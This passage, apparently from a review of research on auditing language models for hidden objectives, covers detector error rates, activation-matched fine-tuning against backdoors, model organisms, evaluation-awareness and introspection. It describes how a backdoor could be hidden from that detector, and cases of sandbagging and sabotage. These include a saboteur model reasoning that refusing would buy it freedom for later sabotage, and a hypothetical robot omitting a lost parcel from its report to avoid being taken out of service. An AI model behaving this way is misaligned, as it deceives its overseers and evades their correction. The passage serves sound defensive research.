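The last two rows involve too few models to give reliable rates. An auditor who wrongly flags 78% of harmless models would still clear two in a row about 5% of the time, so clearing both harmless models is only weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, an auditor would have to clear 59 harmless models without a mistake.

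### How much a positive result means

False alarms matter most when hidden objectives are rare. Suppose 1 model in 100 has one, and a detector flags 90% of those models and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 others. The probability that a flagged model has a hidden objective is therefore

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

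A negative result is more informative in this example, because only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged models have a hidden objective, or about 0.1%.

The share of flagged models that actually have a hidden objective depends heavily on how common such objectives are, which nobody knows. It would be two-thirds if 1 model in 10 had one, but less than 2% if 1 in 1,000 did.

If a second test had the same error rates, made its errors independently of the first, and also flagged the model, the probability would rise from 15% to about 77%. But agreement between tests adds little evidence if they fail for the same reason. For example, the sandbagging auditors' prompts and probes both produced false alarms on models with distracting habits.

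### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A newer method looks for hidden behaviour without assuming what it is. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, designed it for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger, and for similar conditional behaviours. The method works as follows:

1. Take the suspect model and a public model that is assumed to be clean.
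2. Train the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The result is called the reference.
3. Run the suspect and the reference on a wider range of prompts, and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

One of the scores adds up the differences in direction across all layers:

s(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(r_ℓ(x), h_ℓ(x))],

where r_ℓ(x) and h_ℓ(x) are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer ℓ for prompt x. Ordinary prompts hardly ever contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The two models should then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or resemble it.

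In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. None contained the exact trigger, but the group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with fictional franchises scored 2.7 above. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the ranking could guess the trigger.

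They measured how close to the top the relevant groups ranked, using a score called nDCG. If only one group is relevant and it has rank r, the score is 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth.

| Hidden behaviour | nDCG | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors (eight models) | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.16 to 0.31 |
| Sandbagging | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 1.00 | 0.14 |
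| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The perfect score for cheating is based on a single relevant group, and the researchers deliberately included some groups close to the behaviours they were testing for. The score is also not a hit rate, and the method has no published false-alarm rate for whole models. Some prompts will always rank highest, even in a harmless model, so an auditor who investigates the top 5% of groups will have 26 to check for every model. A person still has to decide whether any of them points to something real.

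Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. They conclude that this suppresses the signal only by weakening the backdoor, but their results suggest that an attacker could hide a backdoor that still works some of the time. In one version, the backdoor worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

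A more basic limit is that the method could find an agent that waits for a particular signal but miss an inner optimiser that uses a slightly wrong objective all the time. If the suspect pursues its own objective on ordinary prompts too, the reference will learn to reproduce that computation, and the difference between the two will disappear.

### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

Detection rates on model organisms are useful only if the planted behaviours resemble ones that arise naturally. Narrow training can leave traces throughout a network that make the planted behaviour unusually easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested how much this depends on the training method in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines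 in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

One of their detectors was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases on average. The researchers then trained new models, called students, on text written by the original models, their teachers. The students showed their quirks about as often as their teachers did, but the oracle's success rate fell to 16.3%, and to 5.6% for students whose teachers had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. This may be because the students saw the quirk only in their teachers' normal writing, not in the unnatural training texts.

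Mixing unrelated text into the training data, a common way to make model organisms more realistic, did not reliably make the quirks harder to find. It lowered the oracle's accuracy in two comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

Training damage can also make a behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 released models that used a hidden rule to decide questions such as whether to buy a car. The models' written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original model's, and their conversation had deteriorated. When the researchers retrained the models with a gentler method, those that regained the most general ability also tended to show the largest improvement in how well a simple reading of their middle layers revealed the rule. Among 19 of the quirk models, the more capable ones were also easier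 to read in this way. These are correlations, but they mean that a damaged model organism can make a detector look worse than it is, as well as better.

A detection rate therefore depends on how the behaviour was planted. In *AuditBench*, average success across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% for the hardest. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours that form earlier in training to be even harder to detect, though they did not test this. Their best results came from comparing a model with a version that lacked the planted behaviour, and auditors may have no such version if an objective arose gradually during a model's original training.

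### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will make an audit look better than it should. A deceptively aligned model could escape notice this way. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can already behave differently during evaluations. Suppose guilty models recognise the test half the time, and the detector in the base-rate example misses them whenever they do. Its hit rate falls from 90% to 45%, and the share of flagged models that are guilty falls from 15% to about 8%.

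A longer audit gives a model more chances to mistake a test for real use and commit sabotage. If it recognised 99% of test conversations and committed sabotage in a tenth of the others, the chance of at least one act of sabotage in 2,100 conversations would be about 88%. But this assumes that recognising one test doesn't affect the model's chance of recognising another. If all the conversations share some artificial feature, a model that notices it may never commit sabotage during the audit. A few acts of sabotage are also easy to overlook, as happened with the automated agent in the sabotage audit.

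One of the saboteurs in that audit considered whether it was being tested. When an employee pressed it to release another AI model without authorisation, it wrote in its reasoning that refusing could build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then found that the authorisation code did not exist, and refused. A harmless model would also have refused, so only the reasoning revealed its intent to sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues did not train any saboteurs to recognise and evade tests, so their audit's success at detecting overt sabotage may not extend to models that do.

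### Written reasoning

Auditors cannot count on a model's written reasoning to be this revealing. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers directly to underperform, so the models could do so without writing out a plan. Haselhorst and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models can also sandbag without revealing it in their written reasoning. Training rewarded the car-buying models only for a "yes" or "no", and when the researchers asked one for an explanation, it gave none, although a definite rule determined its answers.

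A model's reasoning can be informative even when training did not aim for it. The researchers removed the written plans from the examples before training the saboteurs on them, yet two of these models still stated their intention to sabotage during the audit. A stated plan is therefore good grounds for further investigation, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a model with a hidden objective would write down its plan, which may differ greatly between training methods.

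### Reports on internal states

Auditors could also ask a model about its internal state. Lindsey reported in 2025 that some Claude models can detect when an experimenter changes their activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied this ability in public models. The experimenters added a pattern that represents a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

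At one injection strength, Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections and never reported one when there was none. A "yes" was therefore strong evidence of an injection. If half of the trials contain an injection, a "no" lowers the probability of one only from 50% to 47%.

The model's activations seem to contain more information about the injection than its answers do. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that produce a default answer of "no". When the experimenters removed from the activations a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8%, but false reports rose to 7.3%. At those rates, if 1 trial in 100 contained an injection, about 8% of the "yes" answers would be correct.

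The ability also depends on training. Before its later training, the same model was about as likely to report an injection when there was none as when there was one. Another model learned to detect injections when trained on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when trained only on good examples.

Detecting an injected concept is very different from reporting a goal, because an injection is a sudden outside disturbance, whereas an objective formed during training would be part of the model's normal activity. A model can also have reason to conceal a goal. Attempts to make models more honest can backfire. In *AuditBench*, adding a direction meant to increase honesty lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they did not have.

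### Harmful behaviour without a harmful part

Nate Soares has argued that harmless parts can combine to produce harmful behaviour, in which case an auditor who checked each part separately would find nothing wrong. Suppose the parcel robot writes a daily report for its supervisor. One part predicts how the supervisor will react to a report, another decides which details to leave out for brevity, and a third chooses the plan that leads to the most deliveries. Each part is useful and harmless on its own, but together they could select a report that omits a lost parcel, because reporting the loss would lead the supervisor to take the robot out of service for a day. The robot would deceive its supervisor even though no part of it represents deception, and a probe trained on examples of lying might not detect this.

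This is a problem for detectors that look for a suspicious component, but an auditor can also compare the robot's report with what happened to the parcels. The human auditor in the sabotage experiment did much the same by reading what the models had done. To make the comparison, the auditor needs a situation in which the parts produce the harmful result and a way to find out what happened. Finding out may be difficult if the robot's report is the only record.

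Comparing whole networks does not fully solve the problem either. A reference model might learn all three of the robot's parts from ordinary prompts and combine them in the same way. Its activations would then differ little from the suspect model's, even while the robot was misleading its supervisor.

The argument is weaker for behaviour that training has reinforced many times, because the network may develop a shared representation for it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found a feature that was active across many seemingly unrelated ways of exploiting reward models. But the planted documents had described all of those behaviours together, which may be why one feature covered them. Training would not have left a distinctive trace of a combination that first arises afterwards.
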